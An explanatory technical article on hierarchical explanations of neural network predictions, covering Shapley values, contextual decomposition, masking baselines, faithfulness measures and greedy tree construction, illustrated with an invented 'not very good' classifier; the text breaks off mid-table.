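# Hierarchical explanations of feature interactions: how the trees are built and what their structure does to faithfulness

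## What a hierarchical explanation shows

A hierarchical explanation explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by sorting the parts of the input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, into nested groups. The smallest groups hold one part each, the largest holds the whole input, and every group has a number for its effect on the prediction. A reader can therefore see when a word pushes the prediction one way on its own and the opposite way when combined with its neighbours. Researchers developed the technique from 2018 onwards, mostly for neural networks that classify text, for example by labelling film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In such text, negation and emphasis often make one word's effect depend on another's.

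A hierarchical explanation is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction at a time rather than the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Most local explanations are flat, giving each word its own score. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the limits of this approach with the phrase "not interesting". One common method scores a word by removing it and recording the change in the output. Removing "interesting" from a negative sentence that contains "not interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so "interesting" receives a negative score. The score correctly records the effect of the deletion, but a reader would conclude that the model treats "interesting" as an unfavourable word. The negative effect comes from the two words together, which a list of single-word scores cannot show.

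### Features, masking and interaction

A *feature* is one unit of the input that an investigator can keep or remove, and the investigator chooses its size. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used words as features for film reviews, whole sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles, and a mixture of image patches and words for captioned pictures. Large language models have widened the range of possible features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists fragments of words, spans, sentences, documents, system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) and retrieved passages. Hierarchical methods can be applied to all of these, according to the same paper, but the investigator has to choose the size of the smallest units in advance. A tree groups upwards from those units, so it shows nothing about what happens inside them.

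*Masking* means removing features from an input, by deletion, padding or replacement, to see how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 existing explanation methods that work this way. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine and how they summarise the result. Most networks cannot process an input with a feature missing, so Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, replaced removed words with the padding token, a blank normally used to bring short texts up to a standard length. They mention that one could instead insert random words from the dataset and average the results, which takes more computation. Other methods in Covert and colleagues' catalogue blur part of an image or train a separate model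 for every subset of features. Each masking rule gives the network different inputs, so the contribution attributed to a feature always depends on the rule as well as the model.

The value v(S) is the model's output when masking has removed every feature outside the set S. This output must be a single number. For a classifier, it is usually the probability of the predicted class or the logit, the raw score from which the network computes that probability. For models that write text, Butler and colleagues used the perplexity of the original answer, which measures how unexpected that answer becomes when part of the input is masked. With n features there are 2^n possible sets S, and a method that only queries the model on masked inputs has just these 2^n values of v(S) to use.

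A *group score* is the single number an explanation gives to a set of features as a whole. The simplest is v(S) itself, measured relative to the output for a fully masked input. Other scores, such as contextual decomposition, use the network's internal layers. An *interaction* is the difference between a group's effect and the sum of its parts' effects. Jin and colleagues take the idea from game theory, where it measures the surplus that two groups of players create by working together.

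### "Not very good"

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) uses the phrase "not very good" as a toy illustration. In the example here, an invented classifier gives made-up values to the phrase and its parts, with positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for criticism.

| Words kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.3 |
| very | 0.2 |
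| good | 2 |
| not, very | −0.2 |
| not, good | −1.5 |
| very, good | 3 |
| not, very, good | −2 |

On its own, "very" has almost no effect, but it adds a full point when placed next to "good". The separate scores of the two words add up to 2.2, while "very good" scores 3, so their interaction is 0.8. "Not" is also weak by itself, at −0.3. The scores of "not" and "very good" add up to 2.7, but "not very good" scores −2, so the interaction is −4.7. This is larger in magnitude than the score of any single word or group in the table.

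The usual way to turn such a table into one number per word is the *Shapley value*, which game theorists devised to divide a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output over all orders in which the features could be returned to a fully masked input. Three words have six orders. "Good" adds 2 if it returns first, but it adds −1.8 if it returns after "not" and "very", because the output then goes from −0.2 to −2.

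| Order of return | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −0.3 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| not, good, very | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| very, not, good | −0.4 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| very, good, not | −5.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| good, not, very | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| good, very, not | −5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **Average** | **−2.42** | **0.08** | **0.33** |

For n features the same average has a closed form:

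φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come back before i. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) explains that the rule owes its standing to being the only one that satisfies four axioms: the scores add up to the output (efficiency), interchangeable features get equal scores (symmetry), a feature that never changes anything gets zero (null player), and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores (linearity). The same paper puts the limit for exact calculation at about 15 or 20 inputs in most problems, since each further input doubles the number of sets.

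The three values add up to −2, as they should. The score for "good", 0.33, is an average of numbers ranging from −1.8 to 2.8 and is not close to any of them. The scores of "very" and "good" add up to 0.42, whereas the model's output for "very good" is 3. The list doesn't show that those two words made a strongly favourable phrase, or that adding "not" lowered the output from 3 to −2. A model with no interactions, in which "not" always subtracted 2.42, "very" always added 0.08 and "good" always added 0.33, would have the same Shapley values.

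An *explanation tree* is a hierarchy of feature groups, from single features to the whole input, with a score at each group. For this phrase the natural tree joins "very" to "good" and then "not" to the pair:

| Group | Score | Sum of its two parts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 3 | 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 | 0.8 |
| not very good | −2 | −0.3 + 3 = 2.7 | −4.7 |

The tree now shows the reversal. It has five scored groups, counting the three single words, and leaves out "not very" and "not good". Both partly overlap with "very good", which is in the tree, and any two groups in a tree must either be disjoint or have one contain the other. This property is called nesting, and it has drawbacks of its own.

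### How the tree came in

Scores for phrases came before trees. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) worked with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits the network's output into a contribution from a chosen phrase and a remainder that involves everything else. They tested it on "used to be my favorite", a negative phrase from a Yelp review that contains a positive word. Four earlier methods, which score single words, rated "favorite" neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Murdoch, Liu and Yu called "favorite" positive because it had a high coefficient in a separate logistic regression, a much simpler model, so the comparison assumes that the LSTM had learned something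 similar about the word.

A method of this kind scores whichever phrase the user picks, but it doesn't show which phrases are worth picking. A set of n features has 2^n − 1 non-empty groups, which is 7 for three words and 1,048,575 for a sentence of twenty, and a person can look at perhaps a few dozen. Singh and colleagues, two of whom had worked on contextual decomposition, set out to solve this problem. They cited findings from psychology that people prefer explanations that are simple but still informative, and said that no existing method both captured interactions and spared the user a search by hand. They used a clustering procedure to do the search, starting from single features and growing groups where the interaction scores were high, and displayed the result as a tree. A tree that joins two groups at a time has 2n − 1 groups, or 39 for the twenty-word sentence. By their account,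 it was the first hierarchy for interpreting individual predictions of a neural network.

Singh and colleagues give an anecdotal example of a sentence from a film review that an LSTM wrongly classified as positive. In the tree, "a great ensemble cast" correctly scored positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" correctly scored negative. Only the group that joined them had the wrong score. Singh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a mistaken positive interaction between the two phrases, a more specific diagnosis than highlighting single words would allow.

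Chen and colleagues make a similar case with the review "a waste of good performance", which their classifier correctly labelled negative. LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear model to the outputs for masked inputs, picks out "waste", and contextual decomposition picks out "waste of". Neither shows how the classifier handled "good". Chen and colleagues' own method, HEDGE, builds a tree by repeatedly splitting the whole text. The highest-scoring group in its tree is "waste of good", which shows that the words around the favourable "good" outweigh it.

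The networks in these studies were small by present standards. Singh and colleagues explained LSTMs and image classifiers. Jin and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, also explained BERT, a transformer network from 2018. Work on building the trees has continued. *PE* (2024) proposes a faster way to generate hierarchies for text. It criticises HEDGE for ignoring interactions between non-adjacent words, a 2023 successor by Ju and colleagues for being slow, and both for not using grammar.

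### Two other meanings of "hierarchical"

Explanation trees share vocabulary with two ideas that are better seen as alternatives to them. This causes confusion because the papers cite one another.

Statisticians have long used "hierarchy" for a rule about which interactions a model may contain. In *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2012) distinguish strong hierarchy, under which two variables may interact only if each also has an effect of its own, from weak hierarchy, which requires only one of them to have such an effect. An older name for the rule is *heredity*. In its general form, it is the assumption that if a group of variables interacts, so do subsets of that group. Heredity does not sort variables into nested groups. A list of interactions that obeys it can include both "not good" and "very good", but no single tree could hold both because they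 partly overlap.

The remaining sense concerns decision trees, which are predictive models in their own right. Each fork tests the value of a feature, and the path through the forks ends in a prediction. Because people can follow such a path, researchers have trained decision trees to imitate models that are harder to follow. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes an early procedure called Trepan, which queries a neural network and grows a tree that approximates it. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) states that the tree reproduces the network's input-output behaviour but works in a completely different way. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used a decision tree to imitate a model of diabetes risk. These trees usually describe a model's general behaviour, whereas an explanation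 tree describes one prediction. They also handle interactions differently. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four algorithms that fit a simple additive model within each branch and rely on well-placed forks to capture interactions. Each branch covers a range of feature values, such as patients over a certain age, rather than a group of words.

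Butler and colleagues' method combines both of these senses. They call interactions in language models hierarchical because large interactions tend to occur with their subsets (heredity), and they fit an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs as a stand-in for the model. The method produces a list of interactions, not an explanation tree. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I Trust You More?*, borrowed the term "hierarchical explanation" from Singh and colleagues for a display in levels. The bottom level shows the scores of single features and each level above it adds the next strongest interaction, but the procedure doesn't require the groups to nest.

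### Faithful or merely convincing

The tree for "not very good" looks right partly because English speakers already parse the phrase that way, which is not evidence about the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model's output depends on its inputs. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and an explanation can have either without the other.

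*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines faithfulness more ambitiously as accuracy about the model's reasoning process, shows this with a fictional system. The system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and would make better decisions as a result. Yet every highlight misrepresents what drove the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes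 further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

Singh and colleagues collected trust rankings from eleven graduate students, who placed the tree above three flat or phrase-level displays on two of three datasets. On this view, these rankings are evidence of plausibility. They may well affect whether anyone uses the method, but they are not evidence of whether the groups in the tree are the ones that matter to the network.

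Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation short of the model itself loses something. Butler and colleagues use a measure that fits this. They treat the explanation as a formula that predicts v(S) for every set S, and compute

R² = 1 − Σ (predicted v(S) − v(S))² / Σ (v(S) − average v)²

A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. In the invented example, we can predict each row of the table by adding up the Shapley values of the words kept. This gives 0.42 for "very good", where the true value is 3, and −2.42 for "not", where the true value is −0.3. Over all eight rows, R² is about 0.02. This is a harsh test of Shapley values, whose axioms guarantee a fair division of the total, not a good fit to every subset. But the low score is consistent with earlier work reported by Butler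 and colleagues, in which SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, scored below zero on real models. Choosing the three word scores and a constant to fit the table as closely as possible raises R² to 0.58, the most that any list of single-word scores can achieve here, because the other 42 per cent of the variation comes from interaction.

This test cannot yet be applied to the explanation tree. The tree gives scores for five groups, but not for "not good" or "not very", so the test would first need a rule for predicting the groups the tree leaves out.

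## Scoring a group of inputs

The same group of inputs can receive very different scores depending on the scoring method. Methods differ first in the access they need. *Architecture-specific* methods trace the group's contribution through the network's internal computations to the output, which requires the network's weights and a separate rule for each type of layer. *Model-agnostic* methods feed the network altered inputs and record only the outputs. They work on any model, but many of the altered inputs are fragments unlike anything in its training data.

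### Contextual decomposition

The main architecture-specific method is contextual decomposition. Murdoch and colleagues devised it for LSTMs, and Singh and colleagues extended it to other networks, including convolutional image classifiers.

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, the activations, into another. Contextual decomposition splits every activation into β (beta), the contribution of the chosen group, and γ (gamma), the contribution of everything else. At the input, β holds the group's features with zeros elsewhere, and γ holds the remaining features. Each layer has a rule for computing the new β and γ from the old ones, and the two always add up to the network's actual activation. The group score is the β from the last layer. It is part of a logit, so Murdoch and colleagues interpret it like a coefficient in a logistic regression.

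A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a bias b, a constant that belongs to no input. The weights act on β and γ separately, which leaves only the bias to share out. Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the size of the two contributions:

β′ = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b × |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

Convolutional layers follow the same rule, one activation at a time. Most image networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here the group receives whatever it would have produced alone, and γ takes the remainder:

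β′ = ReLU(β)

γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. The rule finds the position of that activation in the network's actual run and copies β and γ from there.

These rules replaced earlier ones. For an activation function σ, Murdoch and colleagues had averaged the group's effect over two cases, one with the rest of the input present and one with it absent. With ζ for the bias, their rule is

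β′ = ½[σ(β + γ + ζ) − σ(γ + ζ)] + ½[σ(β + ζ) − σ(ζ)]

which is the Shapley value of a game with two players, the group and the rest. LSTMs need one more rule, because they multiply activations by one another to control what stays in memory. Murdoch and colleagues expand each product and assign to β only the terms in which the phrase meets itself or a bias. A term that multiplies something from the phrase by something from outside it goes to γ.

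Singh and colleagues first applied the old rules unchanged to convolutional networks, as another group was doing at the same time, and found that these rules worked badly on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Splitting the bias made the heat maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule stopped scores from growing unrealistically large in parts of the image that should not have mattered. Neither change made much difference on their smaller networks for film reviews and handwritten digits. The evidence for both changes is that the heat maps looked more sensible, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Murdoch and colleagues had also chosen some details by their results. They put the bias first in the averaging because this improved the scores, and they left one of the LSTM's gates whole because decomposing it did not improve them.

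### A small layer with numbers

Suppose a convolutional filter with a bias of 1 is applied at two neighbouring positions in an image. At the first position, the group contributes 3 and the rest of the image contributes −1. At the second, the group contributes 4 and the rest contributes −6. A ReLU and a max-pooling layer follow.

| Step | First position: β | γ | Total | Second position: β | γ | Total |
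|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted inputs | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| After the bias | 3.75 | −0.75 | 3 | 4.4 | −5.4 | −1 |
| After the ReLU | 3.75 | −0.75 | 3 | 4.4 | −4.4 | 0 |

At the first position, the group supplies three quarters of the total size (3 out of 3 + 1), so it receives three quarters of the bias. Max-pooling then picks this position, where the network's activation is 3, and the group's score is 3.75.

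At the second position the network's activation is 0, but the rule assigns 4.4 to the group and −4.4 to the rest. The group's score is what it would have contributed without opposition from the other inputs, and the effect of that opposition goes into γ. A word like "not" works mainly by suppressing its neighbours, so most of its effect goes into γ and appears in the tree only when "not" joins the words it suppresses.

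β and γ add up to the true activation in every row, but that would hold for any split, so the sum gives no reason to prefer this one. The older averaging rule gives the group 3 at the first position and 2 at the second, where the new rules give 3.75 and 4.4. An investigator who ignores the inner steps and only queries this layer gets two further answers. With the rest of the image set to zero the output is 5, which is 4 more than the output for an empty image. With the group set to zero the output falls from 3 to 0, a difference of 3.

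The new rules are closely related to querying. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs with no biases and no max-pooling, β is exactly the output for an input with zeros outside the group, because each step applies the network's own operation to β alone. The two methods differ only where the network has biases or other kinds of layer. Singh and colleagues observed a similar relationship in a 16-layer image network, where in the early layers the decomposition resembled the result of zeroing part of the image, but in the later layers it diverged from that result.

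### Scores from outputs alone

The two simplest model-agnostic scores are opposites. One removes the group from the full input and records the fall in the output, v(all) − v(all without S). This is usually called occlusion or, for a single feature, leave-one-out. The other keeps the group and masks everything else, v(S) − v(none). For the invented classifier of "not very good", the two scores disagree about almost everything:

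| Group | Kept alone | Removed from the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | −1.8 |
| very good | 3 | −1.7 |
| not | −0.3 | −5 |
| not very good | −2 | −2 |

The removal score includes every interaction between the group and the words outside it, so "good" comes out negative, as "interesting" did in "not interesting". The score for the group alone excludes them, so "good" looks positive and "not" almost neutral. The second score is more useful at the bottom of a tree, because the reader can then see how the effect changes as words join the group.

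Another weakness of removal, which *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out, is that removing one word may make another more important. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either would be enough for a favourable verdict, removing one changes little, so both score near zero. Scoring each word with all the others removed would show that both are favourable.

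In HEDGE, Chen and colleagues keep the group, pad the other words and measure the margin over the next-best class:

ψ(S) = f(predicted class | S) − largest f(any other class | S)

Here f is the model's probability for a class. The margin matters when there are three or more classes. If a phrase gives the predicted class a probability of 0.45, its margin is 0.01 when the other two classes get 0.44 and 0.11, but 0.17 when they get 0.28 and 0.27. With two classes the margin is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the predicted class, so it ranks groups exactly as p does. Both datasets on which Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE have two classes, so their results do not show whether the margin helps. The formula also does not subtract the score of an empty input. If the classifier gives an input containing only padding a 0.7 probability of being favourable, a group that has no effect scores 0.4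 in a favourable review.

*Sampling and Occlusion* (SOC), one of two methods that Jin and colleagues propose, removes the phrase from many versions of the sentence. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", it keeps "very", replaces the words next to it with others that a language model considers likely, and records how much the classifier's output changes when a padding token takes the place of "very". It then repeats this with new neighbours and averages the changes:

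φ(p) = (1/K) Σ [ s(sampled text) − s(sampled text with p padded) ]

In this formula, p is the phrase, s is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability, and K is the number of samples. Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples and replaced 10 neighbouring words. They trained their language model, a bidirectional LSTM, on the classifier's training texts. Real sentences containing the phrase would serve the same purpose, but most longer phrases occur too rarely in the training data.

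### Whether neighbours should affect a phrase's score

SOC addresses a criticism of contextual decomposition, that a word's score can include effects from the words around it. If the score of "good" already includes some of the effect of "not", the tree shows the wrong interaction where the two words join. Jin and colleagues therefore require *context independence*, meaning that a phrase should keep the same score when the words around it change.

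Contextual decomposition fails this requirement. γ appears inside the formula for β in the older rule and enters through the bias in the newer rules. Suppose that, in the small layer above, the rest of the image contributed −9 at the first position instead of −1. The group's share of the bias would drop from three quarters to one quarter, and its β from 3.75 to 3.25, although nothing in the group had changed. Under the older rule, β would drop from 3 to 1.5. The newer rules, from Singh and colleagues, therefore make β depend less on the surroundings here, and at a single linear layer with a ReLU the shift can never exceed the size of the bias. These shifts can accumulate over many layers. Max-pooling adds to them, because the position it selects depends on the whole image.

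The repair is *Sampling and Contextual Decomposition* (SCD). It keeps the layer-by-layer split but replaces the surroundings with samples from the language model when it decomposes an activation function:

β′ = average over samples of [ σ(h) − σ(h − β) ]

The value h is the total input to the activation function in one sampled sentence, and h − β is that input without the phrase's contribution. Jin and colleagues treat the multiplications inside an LSTM the same way. Neither SCD nor SOC makes a score fully independent of context, because both replace only the nearest words and the language model samples the replacements based on the words that remain.

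Because SCD averages over sampled sentences, its score describes a phrase's average effect, which can differ from its effect in the sentence being explained. Suppose a phrase contributes 3 to a unit with a ReLU, and everything else contributes 2, 0 and −5 in three sampled sentences. The phrase raises the unit's output by 3 in the first two sentences and by 0 in the third, so SCD gives it a score of 2. If the sentence being explained resembles the third, the phrase had no effect on this unit there. Jin and colleagues accept this and say that context independence turns hierarchical explanation into a problem of *global* explanation, the study of a model's average behaviour.

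They argue that global scores can still explain a single prediction once a tree arranges them. This is reasonable for the lowest levels, where a reader learns something true about the classifier from seeing that "good" is usually favourable and "not good" is not. But the kind of score changes higher up the tree. SOC can replace most of a short sentence when it scores a single word, but the whole input has no neighbours left to replace, so its score is the actual output minus the output for a fully padded text. Scores therefore shift from describing typical sentences near the bottom to describing this sentence near the top, and the difference between a parent and its children mixes interaction with whatever is unusual about this input.

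The problem is most serious when the classifier made an odd prediction, which is often when someone wants an explanation. If an unusual neighbour made "good" count as unfavourable, sampling would replace that neighbour and give "good" a favourable score. The average also doesn't show how much the samples agreed. Twenty changes of 1 give the same score as ten changes of 4 and ten of −2.

Jin and colleagues also tested a simpler way to score a phrase independently of its context, which is to feed the classifier the phrase alone. They trained an LSTM on ordinary reviews and also on isolated words with inverted labels, so that "good" by itself counted as negative. This did not reduce its accuracy on full sentences. The simple method's word scores then had a correlation of −0.38 with the words' usual meaning, while SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60. The simple method correctly measured the network's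 response to a lone word, but the result shows that a classifier's response to a fragment can be unrelated to its use of the same words in a sentence. This is a risk for every score computed from the group alone, including HEDGE's.

### What to put in place of a missing word

All the model-agnostic scores depend on masking, and both deletion and padding damage the text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves the ungrammatical "This movie great". Replacing a word with a static baseline, such as a padding token or a word vector of zeros, keeps the other words in place but puts something meaningless among them.

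Deletion and padding often produce inputs that are *out of distribution*, meaning they are unlike the data the network trained on. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then scores each word by replacing it with BERT's mask token. Every score depends on the network's prediction for an input containing only the mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. That prediction depends largely on the training settings and the random starting weights, so two equally accurate classifiers could give the same word different scores for reasons unrelated to what they learned about it.

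Researchers disagree about why strange inputs are a problem. A common argument, from earlier work on image networks, is that the output might fall because the input looks strange and not because information was removed. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because changing the features changed the prediction. They object instead that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, when it partly reflects random seeds and settings. On this view, a score on a strange input can accurately record the model's output and still mislead readers about what the model learned.

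A language model can fill the gap left by a removed feature with sampled words, either conditioned on the remaining words or independent of them. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) reports an argument from causality theory that only independent sampling is sound, because removing a feature should break its connection with the rest of the input. However, independently sampled words can produce sentences as odd as those left by padding.

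Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, show that replacements that fit the context too well can hide a word's importance. They examined a method that replaces a word with substitutes generated by BERT. If the context makes the word highly predictable, BERT mostly generates the same word again, so the classifier's output barely changes and the word scores near zero however much the classifier relies on it. On three datasets and six measures, they found no evidence that this method was better than leaving the word out. They did find a consistent benefit, on several measures, from using BERT to fill the gaps in LIME, which masks many words at once. One reason they give for the difference is that deleting a single word hardly reduces a classifier's accuracy, so better replacements have little lost accuracy to restore. Jin and colleagues suggested that SOC could sample a replacement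 for the phrase itself instead of padding it, but they also found no evidence that this improved the scores.

Scoring a group usually means masking more than one word, and a network tends to handle a sentence with one word masked far better than an input that is all padding except for two words. The least familiar inputs therefore come from the single words at the bottom of a tree that scores each group by keeping it alone, and from the large groups near the top of a tree that scores each group by removing it. Scores at two levels of a tree can differ partly because the inputs at one level are less familiar to the network.

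Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the effect in more recent networks. In one example, a vision transformer that correctly detected a brain tumour switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They call this systematic shift *missingness bias* and measure it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class frequencies on randomly masked inputs and those on whole inputs. A classifier that predicts two classes equally often on whole inputs but 80 to 20 on masked ones has a bias of about 0.19. The bias varied strongly with the fraction of features masked, which is consistent with it affecting different levels of a tree differently.

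One remedy is to train the network on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each text to its training batch, with the original label and 50 to 95 per cent of the words masked at random. Accuracy on six datasets fell by only 0.7 points on average, and the networks became much more robust to masking. Training this way improved robustness far more than the choice between deletion, padding and other replacements did. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* likewise relies on a model that supports masking from the start. Both approaches require control over training, and retraining a classifier that is already in use means explaining a different classifier.

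Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's outputs without changing the network. They multiply the logits by a small matrix and add a constant, both fitted so that predictions on masked inputs agree with the network's own predictions on the whole inputs. With two classes, this requires only six fitted numbers. They recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, which for a tree would mean different corrections for small and large groups. They tested the method on medical data, with Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, and found it competitive with methods that need more computation. But if masking has removed all the evidence for a diagnosis, a faithful v(S) should move away from the original prediction, while the correction is fitted to bring it back. The resulting scores also describe the network together with its correction.

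Contextual decomposition does not feed the network masked text, but it still depends on a choice of baseline for absent words. At the input, β is zero for every word outside the group. Using the average activation instead would give different scores.

### Cost and portability

The table compares the cost of scoring one group.

| Score | Access needed | Runs of the network per group | Words outside the group |
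|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | outputs | 1, plus one shared run on the full input | unchanged |
| Group kept alone, HEDGE | outputs | 1 | masked |
| SOC | outputs and a language model | 2K, or 40 with 20 samples | nearest ones sampled |
| Contextual decomposition | weights and every layer | about 1 | kept in γ |
| SCD | weights, every layer and a language model | about K, plus the decomposition | nearest ones sampled |

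Scoring the 39 groups in the tree of a twenty-word sentence takes roughly 39 runs with contextual decomposition or the simple queries, and 1,560 with SOC, plus the language model's computation. Finding the groups and sampling replacements for masked words take extra work. Contextual decomposition takes few runs, but someone has to write and check a rule for each kind of layer. Chen and colleagues cite the deep knowledge of the architecture this requires as a reason to prefer queries. They compared HEDGE with contextual decomposition on an LSTM but reported no figures for contextual decomposition on their convolutional network or on BERT.

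When a company offers a model only through an online interface, users can't retrain it or apply methods that read its layers. Methods that query the model still need more than its text output. HEDGE needs class probabilities, SOC needs the scores behind them, and the correction by Sridhar and colleagues needs logits.

### Contextual decomposition on transformers

Large language models are transformers, whose main operation, *attention*, has no counterpart in LSTMs or older image networks. At each position in the text, attention compares a query vector with the key vectors of other positions. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and attention uses these weights to sum the positions' value vectors. Both the comparison and the weighted sum multiply parts of the input by one another, so every layer mixes a phrase with its surrounding text twice.

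When Jin and colleagues ran the method on BERT in 2019, they left softmax undecomposed. Transformers also rescale their activations repeatedly, and for short phrases Jin and colleagues treated the scaling factor as if the phrase had no influence on it, which improved their results. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, supplied full rules for attention. Queries, keys and values follow the linear rule with its bias split. After that,

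β(matches) = β(key) · β(query) / √d

β(weights) = softmax(β(matches))

β(output) = β(weights) × β(value)

where d is the length of the vectors, and γ is in each case the true value minus β. As in the LSTM, only products within the group count towards it.

With the rules alone, β and γ could become unstable over many layers, especially where they had opposite signs. Hsu and colleagues dealt with this by setting one of the two to zero and giving the other their sum, so that 3.75 and −0.75 could become 3 and 0. This keeps the total correct but erases the opposition between the group and its surroundings, which a tree should show for a phrase like "not very good". They also had to rescale the scores layer by layer because contributions from different depths differed in size. A single decomposition still takes about as much computation as one run of the network and less than three times the memory.

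Hsu and colleagues instead used the method to score attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and so find the *circuit*, or set of components, responsible for a task. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For each head, β was the difference between its activation on this sentence and its average activation on sentences with random names. On GPT-2 small and a four-layer model, the method recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand. It took seconds, while one earlier automatic method often took hours. However, the hand-found circuits reproduced the models' behaviour better than circuits of the same size found by the method.

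Averages of this kind are easy to compute for sentences built from a template but hard to define for ordinary prose. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, faced this problem when they applied the method to sentiment in Indonesian texts with two Llama-3.2 models, the larger with about 3 billion parameters. They averaged over ordinary examples, with equal numbers from each class so that the baseline would not favour one label. They also changed the score. Hsu and colleagues had ranked heads by the size of β relative to γ, which cannot distinguish a head that supports the right answer from one that opposes it. Nur'aini and colleagues used β for the correct label minus the average β for the other labels, a signed score loosely similar to HEDGE's margin.

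They then checked the scores by intervening in the network. When they replaced the output of the selected heads (about 53 of 672 in the larger model) with its average, accuracy on the Indonesian texts fell by 54 per cent. Doing the same to three other sets of equal size cut it by 4 to 31 per cent. This supports the claim that β can locate important components in a modern transformer, but it does not test scores for phrases. The same rules could start from a phrase, with β set to the phrase's own word vectors, but the choice of baseline and the treatment of opposite signs would then affect every node in the tree.

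## Building the tree from measured interactions

Once groups have scores, an algorithm still has to choose which groups go into the tree. It can't try every tree, because a sentence of twenty words has 1,767,263,190 possible trees if only neighbouring groups may join, and about 8 × 10^21 if any two groups may. All the published methods therefore work greedily, making whichever merge or cut looks best at each step and never undoing it. Their criteria for the best step differ enough to produce different trees from the same model.

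### Two trees by hand

A simple rule is to merge the two groups with the largest interaction, ignoring its sign. For the phrase "not very good" in the invented classifier, the interaction is 0.8 between "very" and "good", −0.1 between "not" and "very", and −3.2 between "not" and "good".

Under the adjacency rule, which allows only neighbours to join, "very" and "good" join first, and "not" joins them at the second step. If any two groups may join, "not" and "good" join first, and "very" joins them at the second step.

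| Merges allowed | First merge | Interaction | Second merge | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | very + good | 0.8 | not + (very good) | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| Any two groups | not + good | −3.2 | very + (not good) | −0.7 | −3.9 |

Every number in both rows is correct for this classifier, but the two trees would give a reader different accounts of it. In the first tree, "not" overturns a strongly favourable phrase, while in the second it overturns a single favourable word and "very" then makes the result slightly worse. The totals agree because the interactions in any tree add up to the score of the whole input minus the scores of the single words, here −2 − 1.9. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the algorithm chose the right groups.

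Each of these interactions is measured between two words with the third masked. The two words may interact differently when the third is present. With "not" kept in the input, the interaction of "very" and "good" is v(not, very, good) − v(not, very) − v(not, good) + v(not) = −2 + 0.2 + 1.5 − 0.3 = −0.6.

| Pair | Third word masked | Average of the two | Third word kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very | −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
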